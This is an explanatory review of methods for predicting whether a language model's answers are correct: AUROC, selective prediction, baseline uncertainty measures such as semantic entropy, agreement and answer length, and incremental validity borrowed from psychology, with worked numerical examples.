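# Whether new features of a language model's output predict correctness beyond standard uncertainty measures

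## The question and the terms it needs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each token. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so researchers have looked for measurable features of the output that differ between the two. A program could use such features to flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones. Candidates include the number of hedging words, the fluency of the prose, and the smoothness or rhythm of the model's uncertainty as it reasons. Much of the recent work was released as preprints, before peer review.

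Suppose a team proposes a new feature of a language model's output and tests it on questions with known answers. The feature separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Answer length in tokens reaches 0.78 on its own, with shorter answers more often right. From these two figures, the team can tell that the feature is associated with correctness, but not whether it adds any information beyond length. The feature might only measure length indirectly, in which case anyone who already has the lengths gains nothing from it. Or it might catch wrong answers that happen to be short, which length misses, and then the two together would predict correctness better than either alone.

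In the preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) counted hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807. Output length alone scored between 0.838 and 0.929 on the same problems, depending on the model. After Althoubi removed the part of the hedge count that length predicts, the remainder scored 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Longer outputs contain more hedges and are more often wrong, and on this benchmark the hedge count added little information beyond length. Althoubi recommends that anyone who proposes a new signal either report the score of length alone beside it or remove length from the signal first. Removing length is the more informative check, because a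 signal can score below length and still contain information that length lacks.

### Signatures, baselines and labels

An output signature is a proposed feature computed from a model's text or token probabilities and claimed to predict whether the answer is correct. The term excludes hidden states, the internal activations from which the model produces its text. Researchers compare a new signature with a baseline set of established predictors and also add it to that set. The baseline set consists of the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, the spread of and agreement among its answers when it answers the same question several times, the length of the answer, and the difficulty of the question. The increment is how much better the set predicts correctness when the signature is added.

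All of this depends on a correctness label, which marks each answer right or wrong. When answers are short, a program can check whether they exactly match a key, as Althoubi did with numbers and option letters. Free-text answers need a similarity score, a human reader or a second model as judge. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, and such judgments have errors of their own.

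Correctness also differs from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in the same way. A feature that predicts error does not necessarily detect lying, because a model can state a falsehood that it believes.

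### AUROC and selective prediction

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half.

Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three wrong answers have scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three wrong answers, which adds 3 to the total. The correct answer at 0.5 scores higher than the wrong answer at 0.2, ties with the one at 0.5 and scores lower than the one at 0.7. A tie counts as half, so this adds 1.5. The total is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75, the figure in the opening case.

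AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm doesn't change it. Reversing the order turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, so a signature with either value separates the answers equally well once its direction is known. Althoubi fixed the direction of every signal in advance for this reason. Ties matter most when a score takes few values. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), models chose for each of 524 items whether to keep or withdraw an answer and whether to bet on it, and the two choices together give a confidence scale with four levels. On such a scale, a large share of the pairs may tie, and each tie adds one half to the count regardless of which answer is correct.

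A user of the model usually has to decide whether to accept a single answer, rather than compare a pair. Selective prediction measures how well a score supports that decision. The system answers only the questions with the best scores, and evaluators measure its accuracy on those. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) credits the idea to Chow in 1970 and to Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on that share, which is the error rate when answers are either right or wrong.

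In the five-answer example, two of the five answers are right, so accuracy over all of them is 40%. If the system keeps only the answers that score 0.7 or more, it keeps two of the five, which is 40% coverage, and one of those two is right. Accuracy rises to 50%, a selective gain of ten percentage points.

If we add two copies of each wrong answer, there are nine wrong answers and two correct ones. The correct answers win 13.5 of the 18 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.75. But the same threshold of 0.7 keeps one correct answer and three wrong ones, and accuracy on the kept answers drops from 50% to 25%. A user therefore can't infer from an AUROC how often an accepted answer will be right without also knowing how often the model is right in general. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the two kinds of measure separately. To summarize selective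 prediction, it compares the whole curve of risk against coverage with that of an ideal ranking, which would reject every false answer before any true one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists the prediction rejection ratio next to AUROC. This ratio uses the same ideal as its upper reference point and random rejection as its lower one.

### Incremental validity in psychology

Psychologists faced the problem of redundant predictors long before language models existed. A new personality test may predict who will do well in a job or respond to treatment, but information already in the person's file may predict the same outcomes. Hunsley and Meyer (2003), in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the response to the 1950s, when some specialists in test theory began to ask that new personnel tests improve on the best methods already available. Sechrest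 gave this requirement its name in 1963, in "Incremental Validity: A Recommendation". He argued that a test meant for practical use has to predict better than the data an assessor collects easily and routinely, which include at least a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. He also wanted a test to improve on simpler and cheaper tests.

Few researchers took up the recommendation. When Garb reviewed the clinical literature in 1984, only 32 studies met his criteria, and nobody had checked many of the tests in common use. One finding was that videotapes of interviews added nothing to the transcripts. By the time of Hunsley and Meyer's review there were scores of such studies, but outside personnel psychology they had not built up into a body of knowledge, partly because researchers paid little attention to how earlier studies had set up the comparison. Hunsley and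 Meyer attribute personnel psychology's lead to its clearly defined outcomes, such as job success and staff turnover, and to employers' strong financial reasons to predict them well. Research on language models shares at least the first advantage, because someone can mark each answer right or wrong, often for thousands of answers. Its researchers therefore have less excuse than clinical researchers for not testing whether a new measure improves prediction.

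Hunsley and Meyer describe a 2000 study by Watkins and Glutting that shows the procedure. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children consists of several subtests, and psychologists had long interpreted the profile of a child's scores across them. Watkins and Glutting predicted reading and mathematics achievement in two samples, one of exceptional students and one nationally representative. They entered the child's mean subtest score into the regression first, because otherwise they could not have determined whether the profile added anything to it. They then entered the scatter of the scores around that mean, and finally the shape of the profile. The mean predicted achievement. Adding scatter did not significantly improve the prediction, but adding shape did.

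The order of entry matters because any predictive power that the mean and the scatter share goes to the mean, which was entered first. Hunsley and Meyer therefore call findings of incremental validity doubly conditional, because they depend not only on the sample and the outcome, as every validity finding does, but also on what the regression already contained. A claim that "this signature adds information" is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline set. This requirement matters more when new measures are easy to invent. Hunsley and Meyer warn that without it, test developers could keep rearranging the same questionnaire items into new scales almost without end, and a program can derive new features from the same token probabilities at least as easily.

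The comparison can also go wrong when the outcome is contaminated, meaning that errors in measuring it correlate with one of the predictors. If teachers rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing their test scores, the test will predict the ratings very well, and any rival measure will look worse than it is. Similarly, if a judge model's mistakes vary with the length of an answer, any feature that also varies with length will seem to predict correctness better than it does.

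Noise in the baseline is a subtler problem. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed by simulation that the usual regressions very often find an increment where none exists, because they treat imperfect measures as perfect. Controlling for a noisy measure of a quantity removes only part of its influence, so a second noisy measure of the same quantity can pick up some of the rest and look like a new source of information. The rate of false findings was highest with large samples and approached 100% in some cases. Language-model studies often have large samples (Althoubi's has 74,944 outputs), and researchers can only estimate question difficulty. If a new feature adds significantly to a rough estimate of difficulty, it may only be improving that estimate.

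### Three claims about a signature

Someone who presents a new feature may be claiming that it predicts correctness, that it adds predictive information beyond standard uncertainty measures, or that it is worth the resources needed to compute it. Each successive claim needs additional evidence.

An AUROC reliably above 0.5 on labelled answers is enough to support the claim that a signature predicts correctness. The feature in the opening case and the raw count of hedges both meet this standard.

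To show that a new feature predicts correctness beyond the baseline set, an analysis must include the baselines. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) did this with length as the baseline. Twelve models rated themselves on several dimensions of competence, and the paper tested whether each rating helped to predict correctness after controlling for the lengths of the prompt and the response. On the standard set of tasks, the effort rating added the most under every version of the control and was the only rating that was significant in all twelve models. It also added the most on harder tasks. Unlike the hedge count, effort predicted correctness beyond a baseline, but controlling for length does not show whether effort would add anything to token probabilities.

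A claim that a new feature improves prediction has to include the size of the gain, because with enough data even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. Medical researchers apply the same reasoning to new markers of disease. The consensus statement *Waist circumference as a vital sign in clinical practice* observes that many markers are still associated with health risk after adjustment for the established ones, but do not meaningfully improve its prediction.

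Whether a signature is worth computing depends on what people do with it. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* summarises the American Heart Association's criteria for new cardiovascular markers, which leave this question to a later stage. A marker first needs proof of concept, then validation in independent populations, then evidence that it adds to standard markers, and only then evidence of its effect on patients and its cost-effectiveness. Personnel psychologists have sometimes inferred usefulness directly from the increment. Schmidt and Hunter reported in 1998 that general mental ability tests correlate at 0.51 with job performance and that adding a sample of actual work raises the correlation to 0.63. They interpreted the increase of 0.12, about 24% of the starting value, as a 24% gain in usefulness to the employer. Hunsley and Meyer note that equating the two is controversial and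 doubt that it carries over directly to clinical work.

It carries over no better to language models, where the same gain in AUROC can take very different amounts of compute. Counting the tokens in an answer takes almost none. A signature that compares ten sampled answers requires the model to write all ten, which takes roughly ten times the compute of writing one. An increment of 0.01 may well justify a feature that a program can read off an existing answer, but the increment has to be much larger to justify a feature that needs nine more answers.

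## The standard uncertainty measures a new feature must beat

The standard measures that need the least computation use the probabilities a model assigns while writing one answer. The rest require the model to answer the same question several times. Each measure has several versions, and whether a new feature seems to improve on it can depend on which version is used.

### Measures from a single answer

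The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the question and on the tokens already written. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

summed log-probability = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ,

and the mean log-probability is this sum divided by n. Neither can rise above zero, and a value nearer zero means that the model gave its answer a higher probability. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the negative mean and so ranks answers in exactly the reverse order.

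The sum and the mean of the tokens' natural log-probabilities can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose a model answers one question with "Paris", a single token with a probability of 0.6, and another with "It is Rome", whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. The sums are −0.51 for "Paris" and −1.36 for "It is Rome", so "Paris" scores better. The means are −0.51 and −0.45, so "It is Rome" scores better.

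Each additional token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Dividing by length corrects this, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret the division as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. That assumption can fail on trivia questions, where the expected answer is a word or two and a long answer may itself be a bad sign. In their tests, dividing predictive entropy (described below) by length made a large difference on CoQA, a set of conversational questions with answers of varied length, but none on the trivia set TriviaQA.

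Log-probability ignores the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Next-token entropy takes them into account. At each position in the answer,

next-token entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where v runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. Researchers usually average the result over the answer. If the model writes a token with a probability of 0.6, its log-probability is −0.51 regardless of how the other 0.4 is distributed. If a single alternative has all of it, the entropy is 0.67. If forty alternatives have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.15.

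### Measures from several answers

Predictive entropy applies the same formula to whole answers:

predictive entropy = −Σ p(s) log p(s),

where s runs over every answer the model could give. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample a number of answers and average −log p(s) over the sample. Answers with very low probabilities dominate this average, so an estimate from a few samples is noisy. A length-normalised version divides each answer's log-probability by its length before averaging.

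Predictive entropy also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. A model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" gets a high entropy although both sentences give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to solve this problem. They sample answers, group those that mean the same, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups:

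semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c. To form the groups, a smaller language model compares pairs of answers in the context of the question. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. Against 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, this comparison was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

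Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" five times and writes "Paris", "Paris", "Paris, France", "It is Paris" and "Lyon". A simple way to estimate both entropies is to use each answer's share of the samples as its probability. As strings, there are four different answers with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their entropy is −(0.4 log 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for five samples is log 5 = 1.61 nats, so by this measure the answers look close to random. Grouping the samples by meaning leaves two answers with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the entropy to −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 nats.

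Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the version that counts samples "discrete semantic entropy". They needed it for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give users token probabilities at the time, and on other models it performed about as well as the version with probabilities. Different estimators of semantic entropy can give different numbers. The formula in Kuhn and colleagues averages −log p(c) over the distinct meanings with equal weight, and for the shares above it gives 0.92 nats instead of 0.50. The method can also group samples incorrectly. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer, even though the dates were compatible.

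Agreement is simpler:

agreement = (number of samples that give the most common answer) ÷ (number of samples).

In the Paris example, agreement is 0.8 if the program treats the four versions of "Paris" as one answer, but only 0.4 if it compares raw strings. The measure comes from a method for choosing answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 outputs per question, each with a reasoning trace (the step-by-step text before the final answer), and kept the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers then began using the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score. Wang and colleagues note that voting works only when final answers come from a fixed set, such as numbers or option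 letters, or when there is a way to decide whether two free-text answers agree.

| Measure | Access needed | Answers per question | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed or mean log-probability | Probability of each written token | 1 | Almost none |
| Next-token entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens at each position | 1 | Almost none |
| Predictive entropy | Probability of each written token | Several, often 10 | Almost none beyond sampling |
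| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text alone for the discrete version | Several, often 10 | Up to 45 comparisons of meaning for 10 answers |
| Agreement | Text alone | Several, from 2 to 40 or more | Extracting and matching final answers |

Generating the samples takes most of the compute, and reasoning models need much more of it. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off, so eight samples with reasoning take about 50,000 tokens per question.

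### How much the scores vary

The AUROC of each of these measures varies, so a new feature has no single score to beat. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested the probability of the answer on three sets of factual questions with six open-weight models. The AUROC ranged from 0.861 to 0.891 on TriviaQA, from 0.731 to 0.785 on Natural Questions, and from 0.695 to 0.747 on WebQuestions. The question set affected the score much more than the model did. With Mistral-7B, for example, the score was 0.871 on TriviaQA and 0.695 on WebQuestions.

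Next-token entropy is even less stable. Althoubi averaged it over the answer tokens of Olmo-3-Think-32B, an open reasoning model, and got an AUROC of 0.389 on the MATH-500 problems and 0.803 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The entropy of the final answers across eight samples was far steadier, with an average AUROC over five benchmarks of between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model tested. A paper that compares its signature with "entropy" therefore has to specify which entropy it uses.

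In Farquhar and colleagues' results, semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, but each figure is an average over several datasets and can hide differences between them. In Kuhn and colleagues' earlier tests, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA with the same model.

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. On a multiple-choice test, a model can guess correctly, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi uses this to derive the maximum possible AUROC, assuming that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a correct guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions, and the maximum AUROC is K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level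 science questions with four options. By this formula, it knew the answers to about 18% of the questions, and more than half of its correct answers were guesses. The maximum AUROC is 0.735, so an agreement score of 0.605 is better than it looks. The same maximum would apply to a new signature tested on these answers.

Differences in grading add to the variation. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* points out that papers on uncertainty use different criteria for a correct answer but compare their results as if the criteria were the same. For example, Kuhn and colleagues accepted any answer whose word overlap with the reference exceeded a fixed threshold, while Althoubi required an exact match. A baseline's published score is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the baseline on the new feature's data.

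### What more samples buy

With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so a large share of the pairs behind its AUROC are ties. More samples give a finer scale. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from more samples for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in their preprint *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, and tested a measure that averages stated confidence with agreement. The table gives the mean AUROC over models and tasks.

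| Tasks | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.749 |

Going from two samples to five added about 0.06 on average in each group of tasks, and going from five to eight added between 0.02 and 0.03. Results varied widely between tasks, and with eight samples, agreement reached 0.900 on AIME but only 0.668 on law. The AIME figure is uncertain because it comes from just 60 problems.

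On the non-mathematical tasks, stated confidence from one sample did about as well as agreement among five. Combining the two measures over two samples beat either one over eight samples in all three groups. A new feature that improves on eight-sample agreement in a reasoning model may therefore be worse than a combination that uses a quarter as many samples. This is a good reason to include stated confidence in the baselines for such models, though many comparisons leave it out.

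### Why beating a weak baseline proves little

On the tasks that Farquhar and colleagues used, length-normalised predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 and semantic entropy had 0.790, averaged over 30 combinations of task and model. A new signature that scored 0.74 on those tasks would beat predictive entropy by about 0.05 and fall short of semantic entropy by about 0.05, so a paper that used only predictive entropy as its baseline could report a gain. Neither difference shows whether the signature adds information to the baseline, but a gain over predictive entropy alone could come entirely from ignoring differences in wording, which semantic entropy already does.

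Sampling settings can weaken a baseline without any change to its formula. Temperature controls how random the samples are. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC from both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy at a temperature of 0.5. They note that earlier work computed predictive entropy at 1.0, which their results suggest would have made it a considerably weaker baseline.

Length normalisation can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of the output behind it. On GSM8K, accuracy was 59.9% with unnormalised probabilities and 74.1% with length-normalised ones, close to the 74.4% of an unweighted vote. These figures measure the accuracy of the chosen answer rather than AUROC, but they show that one version of a probability score can do much worse than another.

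Even a single-answer baseline has stronger and weaker forms. The model may divide its probability between "TV" and "television", so the probability of the token it writes understates its confidence in the answer. Cao and colleagues add the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, along with tokens that begin the text the model goes on to write. This raised the AUROC of answer probability by between 0.011 and 0.057 in all 18 combinations of model and question set, without sampling a second answer. The method requires access to the model's token embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent its vocabulary. Because existing token probabilities can yield gains of this size, beating raw answer probability by 0.03 is only weak evidence that a new signature adds information.

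No single uncertainty measure is always best. In the preprint *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou, Liang and colleagues compared 21 measures on five models, using trivia, mathematics and programming tasks. The results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Deg and EigV, which measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another, performed best overall. A baseline set should therefore contain at least one well-tuned measure based on token probabilities and one based on sampled answers.

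### Errors that repeat in every sample

Semantic entropy and agreement both rely on wrong answers varying between samples. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another sample might well have been different. They state that it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took the answer a model produces when it always chooses the most probable token, then sampled 15 more answers at random. If the original answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they classified it as a self-consistent error. They then built two test sets for each model and question set. Both included correct answers, but one included only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that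 varied between samples.

For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.882 on varying errors and 0.461 on repeated ones. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.821 to 0.923 on varying errors and from 0.363 to 0.543 on repeated ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy is at its minimum when every sample has the same meaning. A correct answer's entropy can therefore at best equal that of a repeated error.

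The results for other measures are more informative, because those measures don't fail by definition. The scores for answer probability fell from 0.648–0.861 to 0.457–0.633. Tan and colleagues also tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. It held up better, but still fell by 0.09 to 0.15 in each comparison, to 0.529–0.750. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states also lost accuracy, so the problem extends beyond measures that count samples.

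Among Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. They also tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error.

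High agreement can also be misleading when it isn't unanimous. Althoubi cites a 2026 audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond when agreement exceeded 0.8. This figure is approximate because students submitted their runs separately and the exact model versions weren't recorded. In the same audit, shuffling the answer options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that some of the agreement reflected a preference for an option's position rather than its content.

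### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models differ from other models in their training data, size and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi's preprint, released in September 2026, avoids this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights. The study covers Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, along with two Olmo-3-Think and two Gemma-3 models. In each of these eight settings, the model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 outputs. The problems came from MATH-500, two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), and two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

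To measure how alike the wrong answers are, Althoubi uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random for the same problem are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, then

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong and give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 1 if all five gave 12, and 0 if all five differed.

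Turning reasoning on raised the average index for all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, with a median increase of 0.133. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32B model. The models also produced far fewer distinct answers on the mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500, for example, the 8B model produced 339 instead of 522. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the models used the same options in both modes but concentrated their errors on fewer of them.

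Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong are different ones, which could bias the comparison. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems without reasoning and to only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median increase of 0.124. Most of the nine confidence intervals included zero, so the evidence for any single benchmark is weaker. The ten original comparisons are also not independent, since they come from just two model sizes in one family.

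Agreement remained a good predictor despite this. With reasoning on, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined, down from 0.952 and 0.869 with reasoning off. The decline was similar for the 32B model.

For each model setting, Althoubi fitted a linear predictor of correctness on MATH-500 with six inputs, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on, so with reasoning on, a higher log-probability lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct. Althoubi's explanation is that the reasoning trace determines the answer before the model writes it, so the probability of the answer tokens reflects how strongly the trace points to that answer, whether or not it is correct.

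The evidence for this reversal is limited because the weights come from one fit per model and have no confidence intervals. Each weight also describes the effect of log-probability with the other five inputs held fixed, so a negative weight does not mean that log-probability alone would score below 0.5. The reversal did not occur at 32B, where the weight was negative with reasoning both on (−0.379) and off (−0.080). Still, the weight was negative for all four reasoning models, so answer-token log-probability is a doubtful baseline for such models if researchers assume in advance that higher is better.

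A new signature can improve most on agreement when the model repeats the same error across samples. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and all of its samples agree on 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In 60 × 10 = 600 of them, both answers have an agreement of 1, and each such tie counts as one half. A signature that ordered all 600 pairs correctly would raise AUROC by 300 / 2,100, or about 0.14. A signature that only measures the spread of the samples in another way would gain nothing, because these samples have no spread. Researchers can test for this improvement by computing the signature's AUROC on just the questions where every sample agrees.

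## Answer length and question difficulty as rival explanations

Language models are wrong more often when their answers are long or the questions are hard. A feature that varies with length or difficulty will therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, but it may add nothing to a prediction that already accounts for length or difficulty. Researchers can measure length easily and exactly, but they can only estimate difficulty, which makes it harder to control for.

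### Why length varies with correctness

Summed log-probability depends on answer length because each extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the sum is −1.05 for a 10-token answer and −10.5 for a 100-token answer. Length can outweigh a large difference in confidence. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a sum of −5.1, which is lower than the −3.6 for a 10-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7.

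Averaging uncertainty scores over tokens makes them depend less on output length, but can also reverse the direction of the dependence. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fitted straight lines to the uncertainty scores of Llama 3.1 8B as a function of output length, with both on normalised scales. For translation from German to English, the slope was 0.445 for the score based on summed log-probability, −0.076 for perplexity and −0.113 for average next-token entropy. Longer translations therefore looked more certain on the two averaged measures. One likely reason is that the model has more context for predicting the later tokens of a longer text.

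Answer length also depends on how difficult the question is. A harder problem takes more steps to solve, and a model that is stuck may try several approaches, so answers get longer as the chance of success falls. Althoubi's averages for Qwen3-8B follow this pattern within each type of benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tokens, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning off | Tokens, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning on |
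|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 1,200 | 84% | 5,251 | 96% |
| AMC (open answers) | 2,269 | 64% | 10,376 | 90% |
| AIME (open answers) | 5,005 | 19% | 16,058 | 72% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 1,136 | 76% | 4,896 | 83% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 1,922 | 50% | 9,458 | 63% |

Across the three mathematics sets, answers get longer as accuracy falls, with reasoning on or off, and the same is true across the two multiple-choice sets. But the pattern doesn't hold between the two types of benchmark. With reasoning on, the model's answers were 70% longer on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond but were right more often. An answer of 12,000 tokens is therefore long for one benchmark and short for another.

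### Length as a predictor

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested the length of the reasoning trace as a confidence score, treating shorter traces as more confident. They tested four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5-32B and two smaller ones derived from Qwen2.5-7B on ten datasets, which included trivia, medical and general-knowledge questions. For each model, length had an average AUROC within 0.02 or 0.03 of that of the confidence the model stated when asked. Length did about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence.

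Devic and colleagues also tested whether length and stated confidence contain different information. They rescaled both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then added them. For the four larger models, the sum predicted correctness better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Length therefore usually added information to stated confidence, and they recommend length as a standard baseline for reasoning models.

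The result holds for newer models too. In the preprint *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on four benchmarks and got average AUROCs for length of 0.701, 0.677 and 0.678. *SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a signature based on hedging and self-checking, describes trace length as inconsistent across models. The *U-Space* averages are similar, but averaging over benchmarks can hide larger differences.

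In Althoubi's data, length generally predicted correctness better on open-ended mathematics, where its AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965, than on multiple-choice questions, where it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. Lucky guesses explain part of this gap because they limit the AUROC that any signature can reach. They matter most on GPQA-Diamond, which has only four options per question. They explain very little on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and higher accuracy, because an AUROC of at least 0.98 is still possible there.

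Length also had a lower AUROC on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, by 0.079 to 0.220 across all eight model settings. Althoubi calls length the least portable signal in the study. But the four benchmarks mix open-ended mathematics with multiple choice, so the drop doesn't show that length fails on new data of the same kind. The highest score of all, 0.965, came from AMC, one of those four.

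Some of length's ability to predict correctness on hard mathematics comes from the output limit. Althoubi capped every answer at 32,768 tokens. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached that limit in 9.2% of its AIME attempts. The grader could not extract an answer from 7.8% of attempts and marked them wrong, which accounts for 28% of the model's AIME errors. Most of these attempts presumably reached the limit, so length identifies them almost automatically. A study that uses length as a baseline should therefore report how many answers the limit cut off.

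### Does reasoning training cause the effect?

Devic and colleagues found that length was a much weaker signal of correctness in the Qwen2.5 models before reasoning training, and they conclude that this training fundamentally changes the relationship between length and accuracy. Althoubi summarises their results as AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60 before training and 0.62 to 0.79 after it.

One possible cause of the length signal is GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that is often used to train reasoning models and can bias the length of their answers. Devic and colleagues report that the signal remains strong after they adjust for this bias. Length also became a useful signal in two of their models, iw-SFT and OpenThinker2, that were trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). This is further evidence against GRPO as the cause, although the two models might have copied the pattern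 from their examples.

Althoubi disputes the conclusion. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it, although Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more closely tied to correctness with reasoning on. The highest value, 0.929, was for Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training. Althoubi proposes answer format as the explanation, because length varies widely on open-ended mathematics and much less on the questions that Devic and colleagues used.

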